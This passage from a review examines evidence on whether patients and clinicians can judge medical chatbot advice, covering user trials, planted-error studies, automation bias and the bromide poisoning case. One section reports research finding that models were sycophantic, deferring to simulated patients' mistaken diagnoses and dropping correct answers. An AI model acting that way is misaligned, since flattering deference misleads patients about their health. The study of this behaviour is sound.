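Choosing the right level of care probably matters more for a patient's safety than naming the right condition. Someone who mistakes a bleed around the brain for a migraine but still goes to hospital has reached people who can treat the bleed. The chatbots made no detectable difference to how well users chose the level of care. The models alone were also much worse at this than at naming conditions, so there was less correct advice for users to lose. On a web page about the trial, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with an online search or their own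 judgment. That fits the result for naming conditions but is too strong for level of care.

The control group also had good alternatives such as the NHS website, so chatbots might compare more favourably in a country without a similar site. The participants were volunteers, paid £2.25 each, who did not feel the pain or fear of a real emergency. All three models came out in 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit.

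### Where the information was lost

The researchers also searched every conversation for the conditions the model had mentioned, which makes it possible to see at which step the right answer was lost.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
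| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points from the full scenario to the conversation, then by at least another 34 from the conversation to the participant's answer.

Missing information explains much of the first drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those 16 participants later mentioned more symptoms, either unprompted or because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although all three details can point to gallstones.

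In another pair of conversations, two participants described the bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is a classic sign of this kind of bleed, and a doctor would have asked about it. But a severe headache with a stiff neck is alarming even without sudden onset, so the advice to lie down was also a plain error by the model.

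The models made other mistakes. Twice, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. One model gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the scenario. Another advised a user in the UK to call a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

The second drop looks more like a failure to tell good advice from bad. The model suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgment added very little.

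Even in this trial, participants were not always given false information. Suppose a chatbot replies that a headache could be caused by migraine, tension or a bleed around the brain. All three are possible, but the user still has to work out which one is an emergency. Checking each statement against a reliable website would not help much, because each would be true. The trial therefore measured failures of communication between users and chatbots, in both directions, as well as users' ability to detect errors.

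Some participants handled the chatbot well. One withheld a symptom and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions. Another, given a kidney stone scenario, steered Llama 3 back to the right conclusion after it misread the symptoms. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's replies could be. One participant justified a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

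A patient may also arrive convinced of a wrong diagnosis. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had GPT-4o-mini play the patient in 1,273 cases from medical exam questions. In the ordinary version, the simulated patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, the patient favoured a wrong diagnosis and stressed whatever supported it, but still mentioned the evidence against it. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of four answers.

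GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% with neutral patients to 73.8% with biased ones, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 72.8% to 65.8%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, no better than random guessing. Zuo and colleagues also stress that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's mistaken belief. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would match the patient's choice a third of the time. The fall in accuracy is much better evidence that the models deferred to the patient. The same sycophancy appeared in the tests with invented diseases and blood tests, and it means that chatbots may be least likely to correct patients who already hold a mistaken belief.

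However, simulated patients are a poor guide to real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the humans did, and struggled with different scenarios. Zuo's figures show that a patient can talk a model out of a right answer, but not how often real patients do.

### Judging answers without the means to check them

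Researchers can measure detection separately by showing everyone the same finished answers and asking whether they are right. Denecke and Gabarron (2026) did this in *But it sounded confident*, an online survey of 115 people, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, on two days in August 2025. Participants read 15 short exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and high fever in a child. The researchers generated the exchanges with Genspark, a service that combines several models, and classed ten of the chatbot's replies as accurate and five as inaccurate. Participants rated whether the advice was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, whether they would follow the advice and whether they would seek a second opinion. The survey did not ask them to look anything up, so they relied mainly on what they already knew.

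On average, 75% of participants judged an accurate reply to be accurate. For the inaccurate replies, on average, 58% noticed that something was wrong, 23% thought the advice was accurate and the rest were neutral. These figures varied widely among the five inaccurate replies.

| Inaccurate advice about | Intended tone | Judged accurate | Judged inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | Tentative | 35.7% | 41.7% |
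| Chest pain | Tentative | 27.0% | 41.7% |
| Rash | Confident | 21.7% | 58.3% |
| Child with high fever | Confident | 17.4% | 71.3% |
| Heartburn | Confident | 11.3% | 76.5% |

In Denecke and Gabarron's study, participants rejected the bad advice on heartburn most often and the bad advice on chest pain least often, tied with the headache advice. The researchers nevertheless suggest that people spot false reassurance more easily for symptoms widely known to be dangerous, such as chest pain, than for ambiguous complaints such as heartburn.

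The wording may be a better explanation. The heartburn reply told the user to ignore the problem and said "Heartburn is never dangerous", which many people would doubt. The headache reply said the cause was "probably just eye strain or dehydration" and recommended rest and water, which sounds sensible. Each of the two tentative replies fooled more people than any of the three confident ones. Five replies are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a modest tone can make a wrong answer more believable.

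The intended tone hardly affected how confident the chatbot seemed. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the confident replies 4.9 on average for sounding confident and the tentative ones 5.0. Accuracy had a clearer effect, with all ten accurate replies scoring at least 4.8 and all five inaccurate ones scoring below 4.3. Participants seem to have rated replies as more confident when they already believed the advice, so perceived confidence may be as much a result of trust as a cause of it.

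Disclaimers did not have a consistent effect either. Depending on the scenario, 50% to 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion when the reply included a disclaimer, compared with 41% to 88% when it did not. The 89% figure was for the bad heartburn advice, which most participants had already recognised as wrong, so the disclaimer may not have been the reason.

The survey probably overstates people's ability to detect errors. Participants answered a question about accuracy 15 times in a row, and a third of the replies they saw were wrong, so they had more reason to be suspicious than an ordinary user does. All the detection rates are also uncertain because the researchers decided which replies were accurate without having a clinician check them. Everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, and tone, accuracy and disclaimers did not vary independently.

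Inaccurate advice did lower trust in this survey, by about two points on the seven-point scale. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) concluded that people still trust AI-generated medical advice too much when its accuracy is low (*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*). Both findings can be true, because trust can fall when advice is wrong and still be too high. If 23% of readers accept a wrong reply about chest pain or a child's fever, that is a serious problem even though most readers reject it.

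### Why longer answers seem more reliable

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied the same ability with general-knowledge questions. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o-mini, apparently without web search. The researchers chose questions of mixed difficulty, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

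Some questions were multiple choice, on subjects such as physics, and most participants lacked the expertise to answer them unaided. The others were short-answer trivia questions, which participants were told not to look up. The experiment therefore measured how well people can judge an answer's reliability from its prose.

Participants had little ability to tell the models' correct answers from incorrect ones. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, they had rated the correct one as more likely to be right about 59% to 60% of the time, where chance would give 50% and perfect judgement 100%. The models' internal probabilities, which users do not see, did much better, at about 75% to 78%. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right. In a UC Irvine press release (2025), Steyvers describes "a disconnect between what LLMs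 know and what people think they know".

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Other answers came with no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am sure". People trusted answers with long explanations most and those with none least. But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the measure where 50% is chance, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference small enough to be noise.

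Readers need some knowledge of the subject to spot gaps in a model's explanation. Without it, they can mainly judge whether the text sounds like an explanation. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants went along with the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those same cases, so general distrust of the model would not have helped them.

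Participants rated answers that began "I am not sure" much lower than answers that began "I am sure", for all three models, and they judged reliability better when such phrases matched the model's internal confidence. This seems to conflict with the medical survey, in which tentative wording made little difference. One likely reason is that "I am not sure" is hard to miss, whereas people often say "probably" even when they are fairly certain. The replies in the medical survey also differed in more than tone, so the survey could not isolate the effect of tone.

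Steyvers' participants were not ill and had nothing at stake. A real patient might read more carefully, or might be too worried to. Patients can also look things up, and the experiment did not measure how well that works. Its results do apply when someone reads a chatbot's reply and decides whether to check it.

### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of psychiatric illness and at first said that he took no medicines or supplements.

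The man's blood test showed a chloride level of 126 mmol/L, well above the normal range of 98 to 108. The reading was false because high levels of bromide in the blood can register as chloride on the common laboratory test. After consulting poison control specialists, the doctors concluded that he most likely had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which can cause psychiatric, neurological and skin symptoms. During his first 24 hours in hospital he became more paranoid, began to see and hear things that were not there, and tried to escape. The doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. He recovered over three weeks with intravenous fluids and an antipsychotic drug. His bromide level turned out to be 1,700 mg/L, more than 230 times the top of the reference range.

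When the patient had improved enough to explain, he told the doctors that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride). He was surprised to find only advice on cutting down sodium, and decided to cut out chloride as a personal experiment. He had read in ChatGPT's answers that bromide can replace chloride. He then bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

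The doctors never saw the conversation. Based on the timing, they think the man used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but they do not know what he asked, what the chatbot answered or whether the answer included a warning. They write that the suggested swap was "likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning, and the chatbot did not ask why they wanted to know. Their test shows that the model could produce such an answer, but not that the man received one.

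Press coverage was less careful, with the Jerusalem Post reporting as fact that ChatGPT had suggested replacing sodium chloride with sodium bromide. The kind of failure depends on what the man asked and what the chatbot answered. If he asked for a salt substitute to eat and it recommended bromide, the answer was dangerously false. If he asked a general chemistry question, the answer may have been true, and the harm came from a missing warning and his unstated purpose. This would resemble the conversations in the Oxford trial in which the user left out an important detail.

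It is also uncertain how much the chatbot contributed. The man had decided to remove chloride before he began eating bromide, and he already distilled his own water and kept to a diet so restrictive that he was short of vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate. But in his own reading he had found only advice about sodium, so the idea of bromide plausibly came from the chatbot. He had studied nutrition at college, but this evidently did not help him see the danger.

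OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of use. These state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. The company also told The Jerusalem Post that it trains its systems to encourage people to seek professional guidance. If the chatbot answered the man as it did in the doctors' test, that training did not lead it to warn him.

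Bromide poisoning is much older than chatbots. Eichenberger and colleagues note that it may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide. The US Food and Drug Administration eliminated its use between 1975 and 1989, but doctors have since reported cases linked to dietary supplements and sedatives. Psychiatric Times (2025) suggests that the patient's hallucinations are arguably more relevant to psychiatrists than the AI.

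### Why individual cases give no rate of harm

Case reports cannot show how often chatbot advice harms people, because calculating a rate requires the number of people harmed and the number who could have been, and a case report usually describes one harmed person. That person appears in a journal only if they become ill enough to see a doctor, mention the chatbot, and have a doctor who considers the case unusual enough to write up. The man with bromism told his doctors about the sodium bromide and ChatGPT only after treatment had begun to work. A patient who died, or who never connected the illness to a chatbot's advice, would probably not appear in the literature.

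The number of people exposed is very large but poorly known. OpenAI estimates 40 million health questions a day, or about 14.6 billion a year. If one question in a million led to an injury, there would be 14,600 injuries a year. Journals might describe only a handful of them, and might describe the same number if the true rate were ten times higher or lower.

Lawsuits have a similar problem. People sue when the injury is severe, the defendant can pay and a lawyer thinks the case can succeed. The complaint presents one side's account, and many cases settle before a court decides what caused the harm. Unlike doctors writing a case report, a court can order a company to hand over the conversation. The conversation could settle the question that the doctors in the bromide case had to leave open, but it would still not show how often such harm occurs.

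Even doctors who know a patient well find it difficult to establish whether a chatbot caused the patient's psychosis. In *You're Not Crazy*, a report on a patient who developed psychosis, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) note that such cases have increasingly appeared in the media. They consider it unclear whether chatbots bring on psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well or worsen an existing illness. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may also use a chatbot more, so heavy use before a breakdown could be a symptom.

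Another kind of harm rarely appears in journals because nobody is injured. In a blog post from Johns Hopkins Medicine, a hospital doctor recalls a patient who brought in a chatbot's dramatic recommendation about a mildly abnormal test result. The patient had understood the chatbot correctly, but its advice lacked the clinical context needed to interpret the number. The doctor also saw a benefit, because the chatbot had prompted the patient to look at the results and ask about them. Episodes like this can cause worry, extra appointments and unnecessary tests, and they may be far more common than poisonings. In *Attitudes toward the use of ChatGPT to seek oncological information*, an interview-style study about cancer, eight participants (11%) raised the risk that people would misuse ChatGPT, frighten themselves and make needless decisions about their care.

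Harm rates cannot be inferred from error rates alone, because a wrong answer injures someone only if they believe it, act on it, and are in a situation where the action is dangerous. Suppose that 5% of answers contain dangerous advice, 23% of readers believe it, half of those act on it, and one in ten of those who act comes to harm. That gives 0.05 × 0.23 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 6 injuries per 10,000 answers. Only the 23% comes from a study, which used five invented exchanges, and reasonable changes to the other three numbers could change the result by a factor of a hundred. A better estimate would require following a large group of chatbot users and a comparable group of non-users, and recording what happened to both.

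### How many people use chatbots for health, and how far they trust them

Surveys show that many people use chatbots for health information, and the number is probably growing. In a 2024 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, about one in six American adults said they did so at least once a month. By April 2026, according to OrthoAtlanta's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026), a recent KFF poll had found that about one-third of adults use AI for health advice. Some of this increase may come from the wording, since someone who asked one question in a year might count in the second figure but not the first. Zuo and colleagues cite an Australian survey in which 9.9% of people had sought medical information from ChatGPT in the previous six months.

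Company figures need similar care. Some accounts report OpenAI's figure of 40 million as a number of questions, while others, including Riddle (2026) in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, report it as a number of people. The two can differ widely because one person can ask many questions.

People may use a chatbot without fully trusting it. Someone may ask about a rash because the chatbot is free and available at midnight, and still intend to see a doctor. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, 45% of participants had used a chatbot for medical advice, and a recurring theme in the comments was greater trust in health professionals than in chatbots. Two language models sorted these comments without a human check, so the theme is a rough indication at best. Participants' ratings gave no clear sign that experience makes people warier. Those who had never asked a chatbot for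 medical advice trusted the replies slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither age nor confidence in understanding health information had a significant effect.

After the task, participants in the Oxford trial rated whether they would recommend language models to family and friends. Those who had used GPT-4o were significantly more willing than the control group to recommend them for medical purposes, even though they had chosen the right level of care no more often and had named a relevant condition less often. Nobody had told them their scores, and patients at home usually don't get a score either. Users of Llama 3 and Command R+ did equally poorly but were no more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots.

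## Do clinicians catch a chatbot's mistakes?

Doctors and nurses know enough medicine to spot many errors that a patient would miss, but they still follow a good deal of the wrong advice when researchers deliberately put errors into an AI system's answers. In the trials closest to ordinary chatbot use, they followed roughly a third to a half of the wrong advice, even after training in AI.

### Trials with planted errors

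Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six clinical vignettes. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what AI models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, apparently without web search) as well as ordinary reference sources. Half of the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

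In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Doctors given error-free advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice.

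These averages cover all six cases, so the effect on the three flawed ones was probably about twice as large. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, doctors offered flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in about 54% to 62% of the flawed cases. Some of these doctors never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

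The trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. It therefore shows that the course did not prevent automation bias (accepting a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it), but it cannot show whether the course reduced it. The trial also had no group working without AI. Good advice helped the control group, which accounts for part of the 14-point gap, so the flawed advice may have lowered performance by less than 14 points compared with no advice.

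Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with a newer chatbot in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a coloured warning light based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Doctors without the warnings could evidently have done better, but because every doctor received errors, the trial cannot show how much the errors lowered their scores.

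A third experiment directly measured how often people accept bad advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 people who said they were registered nurses and nine who said they were physicians. Each read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation generated with GPT-4. In 11 cases, these were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones.

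They did this even though the software showed them after every case whether the advice had been right, and added or deducted points. They also reported about 0.8 points less trust in the wrong recommendations on a seven-point scale, so many apparently accepted advice they doubted. The 50% may be slightly low, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. The participants came from a paid online panel and nobody checked their credentials, so it is also uncertain how well the result applies to practising clinicians.

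### Earlier evidence from medical images

The best-known benchmark for this kind of error is an experiment with mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Its AI system was simulated and was not a chatbot. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned each mammogram to a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks, after seeing a category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

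| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that checked only those cases would have seen little difference between a beginner and an expert. When the suggestions were wrong, the groups differed, and even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

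These figures probably exaggerate the effect in a real clinic. Sánchez notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. A BI-RADS category is also a matter of judgement, and a radiologist torn between two neighbouring categories could easily follow a suggestion. A doctor might find it easier to reject a chatbot's diagnosis if it contradicts a blood test.

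A larger study, also with images, found the same pattern. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 doctors and nurses to judge from photographs whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. They first worked alone, then with recommendations from an image classifier, some of which were wrong. The odds of a correct decision were ten times higher when the recommendation was right than when it was wrong.

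The paper's abstract describes this as "ten times more likely" to be correct, which overstates the effect, because the odds were ten times higher, not the probability. If clinicians given wrong advice are right half the time, their odds of being right are 1 to 1. Correct advice would raise those odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%, which is less than double the original 50%. That is still a large difference, but introducing the system had no clear effect on overall accuracy, since the gains from good advice roughly offset the harm from bad advice.

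### When does advice help on balance?

Whether clinicians are better off with advice depends on how often it is right, as well as how they respond to it. Suppose that a clinician's accuracy is A with right advice, B with wrong advice and C with none. If the advice is right in a share p of cases, average accuracy with advice is pA + (1 − p)B. This is higher than C when:

p > (C − B)/(A − B)

The inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Their unaided accuracy has to be assumed, and 60% is plausible. If so, suggestions raise accuracy only when more than (60 − 19.8)/(79.7 − 19.8), or 67%, of them are correct. In the main part of the experiment, 28 of 40 suggestions (70%) were correct, so they would have raised accuracy only slightly, to 61.7%.

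The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, but they may have needed a system at least as accurate as their less experienced colleagues did, because they already knew more of the answers and had less to gain from good advice. If their unaided accuracy was 75%, the system had to be right more than (75 − 45.5)/(82.3 − 45.5), or 80%, of the time to improve it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured all three quantities, so none has to be assumed. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw answers from a system called CORA and could change their own. CORA runs on Llama-4 Scout and searches a fixed library of guidelines and a textbook. The researchers did not plant the errors in its answers.

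Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of cases, and that the physicians' final accuracy was 89.6% when CORA was right and 33.7% when CORA was wrong. With these numbers, the formula gives a threshold of 66%.

But this threshold is too high, because it was calculated as if the physicians' unaided accuracy were the same on the questions CORA got right and the ones it got wrong. Unaided, they had scored 73% on the first set and 52% on the second. Compared with these separate baselines, right advice raised accuracy by 16.1 points and wrong advice lowered it by 18.5. The break-even point is therefore 18.5 / (16.1 + 18.5), or 53%.

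In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025), people read X-ray images with a heatmap and a yes-or-no decision from an AI system. Correct feedback raised their accuracy more than incorrect feedback lowered it, even among students.

| Participants | Gain from right advice (points) | Loss from wrong advice (points) | Advice helps if right more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
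| Inexperienced radiologists, assuming 60% unaided | 19.7 | 40.2 | 67% |
| Very experienced radiologists, assuming 75% unaided | 7.3 | 29.5 | 80% |
| Physicians using CORA | 16.1 | 18.5 | 53% |
| All participants in the radiography study | 13.4 | 4.8 | 26% |
| Students in the radiography study | 13.0 | 9.6 | 42% |

The thresholds vary so much that no single level of accuracy makes a chatbot safe for clinicians in general. A chatbot that is right 60% of the time would help in some of these settings and do harm in others.

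The formula's most important omission is the severity of errors, so it counts a missed case of meningitis the same as a wrong name for a harmless rash. In the CORA study, corrections outnumbered spoiled answers by 4.8 to 1, so the advice would have done net harm if the average spoiled answer was more than 4.8 times as dangerous as the average error it corrected. The study did not measure how dangerous the errors were, but a ratio that high is quite possible, since the NOHARM benchmark counts a severe harm 24 times as much as a mild one.

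The formula also treats B as fixed, although B may fall as a system improves and clinicians check it less. Planted-error trials cannot easily measure this drop because they need many errors in a short session, which may make participants suspicious.

C can change too. Sánchez describes a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland who began using AI to detect adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In procedures done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so something other than AI use may have caused the fall. If the endoscopists lost skill, C would be lower and the formula would make AI look more useful, even though patients were worse off whenever the system was unavailable.

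Advice can also mislead by leaving something out. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers when working alone. With an AI system that failed to flag those cancers, they found 39%. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites older work in which faulty computer prompts also led readers to miss cancers they had found unaided. These results are relevant to chatbots because most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. They also weaken the argument that a doctor reading a chatbot's answer will fill in whatever is missing.

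### Does experience protect clinicians?

Experience helps, but skill at the task seems to matter more than age or seniority. In the wound study, clinicians with longer work experience had 1.89 times the odds of a correct decision, and those who had done well without AI had 2.44 times the odds. The advice itself had a much larger effect than either.

*Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024) reported on 210 nurses and doctors, apparently from the same experiment, in which half of the recommendations were wrong. On a scale where 1 means agreeing with every wrong recommendation and "not sure" counts as half an agreement, clinicians without certified training in wound care averaged 0.46 and those with it averaged 0.29. Age made no difference. The training was not randomly assigned, so clinicians who chose it may already have been more careful.

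Kücking and colleagues point out that non-specialists, who could benefit most from advice, are also the most likely to follow it when it is wrong. This makes it hard to decide who should use such a system. A chatbot that answers dermatology questions better than a family doctor can help that doctor, but the doctor may not know enough to tell when it is wrong.

In interviews, doctors seem more resistant to chatbots' mistakes than they do in the experiments. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, one trainee said, "If AI gives me an answer, I would never simply adopt it". Most of those interviewed had come across false information or made-up references from chatbots, but three acknowledged that a chatbot's output had nearly swayed them too much. People may overestimate how good they are at catching errors, because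 they can't recall the ones they missed.

Seeing how patients fare may not quickly correct a clinician's trust in an AI system either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. All the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the results of treatment. Real outcomes would usually be harder to learn from, because they arrive later and have many possible causes.

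Physicians can also rely too much on advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or from a human expert. A general warning about AI is therefore less likely to solve the problem.

### Explanations and citations

An explanation ought to help a doctor catch a chatbot's mistake, because the doctor can look for the step where the reasoning goes wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 radiologists in the United States in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one image. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4, apparently without web search, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little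 or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning did best, with accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. The figures for wrong diagnoses only partly support this. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, which is much lower than the 63% to 80% with the list but similar to the 25% to 31% with little or no explanation.

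The results therefore show more clearly that a ranked list is harmful than that step-by-step reasoning is protective. A list of five diagnoses may look complete, so a radiologist may stop considering others. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from GPT-4's own accuracy, which was 80% when it gave its reasoning and 75% when it gave a plain answer. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. The comparison also rests on few errors, since 80% accuracy on 20 cases leaves only four wrong diagnoses.

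Other experiments cast doubt on whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

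Citations may be even more persuasive. In the CORA study, physicians judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then decided whether to change their own. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

Physicians who had been wrong were also more likely to switch to CORA's right answer when they thought a citation supported it (76.9% of the time, compared with 34.0% when they did not). The citations that seemed to support CORA's wrong answers did not actually support them, and they misled these physicians even with the relevant sentences highlighted.

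The figures on resistance to wrong advice are based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to think the cited text supported it. Chanda and colleagues therefore call for experiments that vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately.

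### Time to check

Lack of time cannot explain all of these failures. The doctors in Qazi's 2025 trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and could consult other sources, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. A hospital doctor may have less time and more interruptions.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affected pathologists and other medical experts as they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI system. In roughly 7% of assessments, wrong advice from the system led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above or below 25%. This rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

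That experiment also shows that advice does not always help on balance. Experts changed from wrong to right in 29 of 560 assessments and from right to wrong in 38.

In Choudhury's study, one group of participants had 45 seconds per case and the other had no fixed limit. But the two groups read different cases, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the time limit from the effect of the cases.

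### The case for a net gain

Despite the failures above, clinicians can do better with a chatbot than without one. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial by the same Lahore team, included a group without AI. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 58 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use LLMs completed the trial. Those with access to a model scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, and took about the same time. The model made its usual mistakes during the trial, so the gain already reflects any effect they had on scores for those cases.

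The result differs sharply from that of an earlier trial in the United States. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two trials don't establish whether the training in Pakistan explains the different results, because neither compared trained with untrained doctors. The unaided American doctors also scored much higher than the unaided Pakistani ones, so they had less to gain.

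More recent trials also point towards a benefit. According to *AI Consilium*, Everett and colleagues (2026) found that doctors did better with an AI system than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o and a library of clinical guidelines suggested diagnoses during the conversation. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. The design favoured the assistant, because unassisted doctors could not look anything up. One of the study's authors also works for the company that makes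 the assistant.

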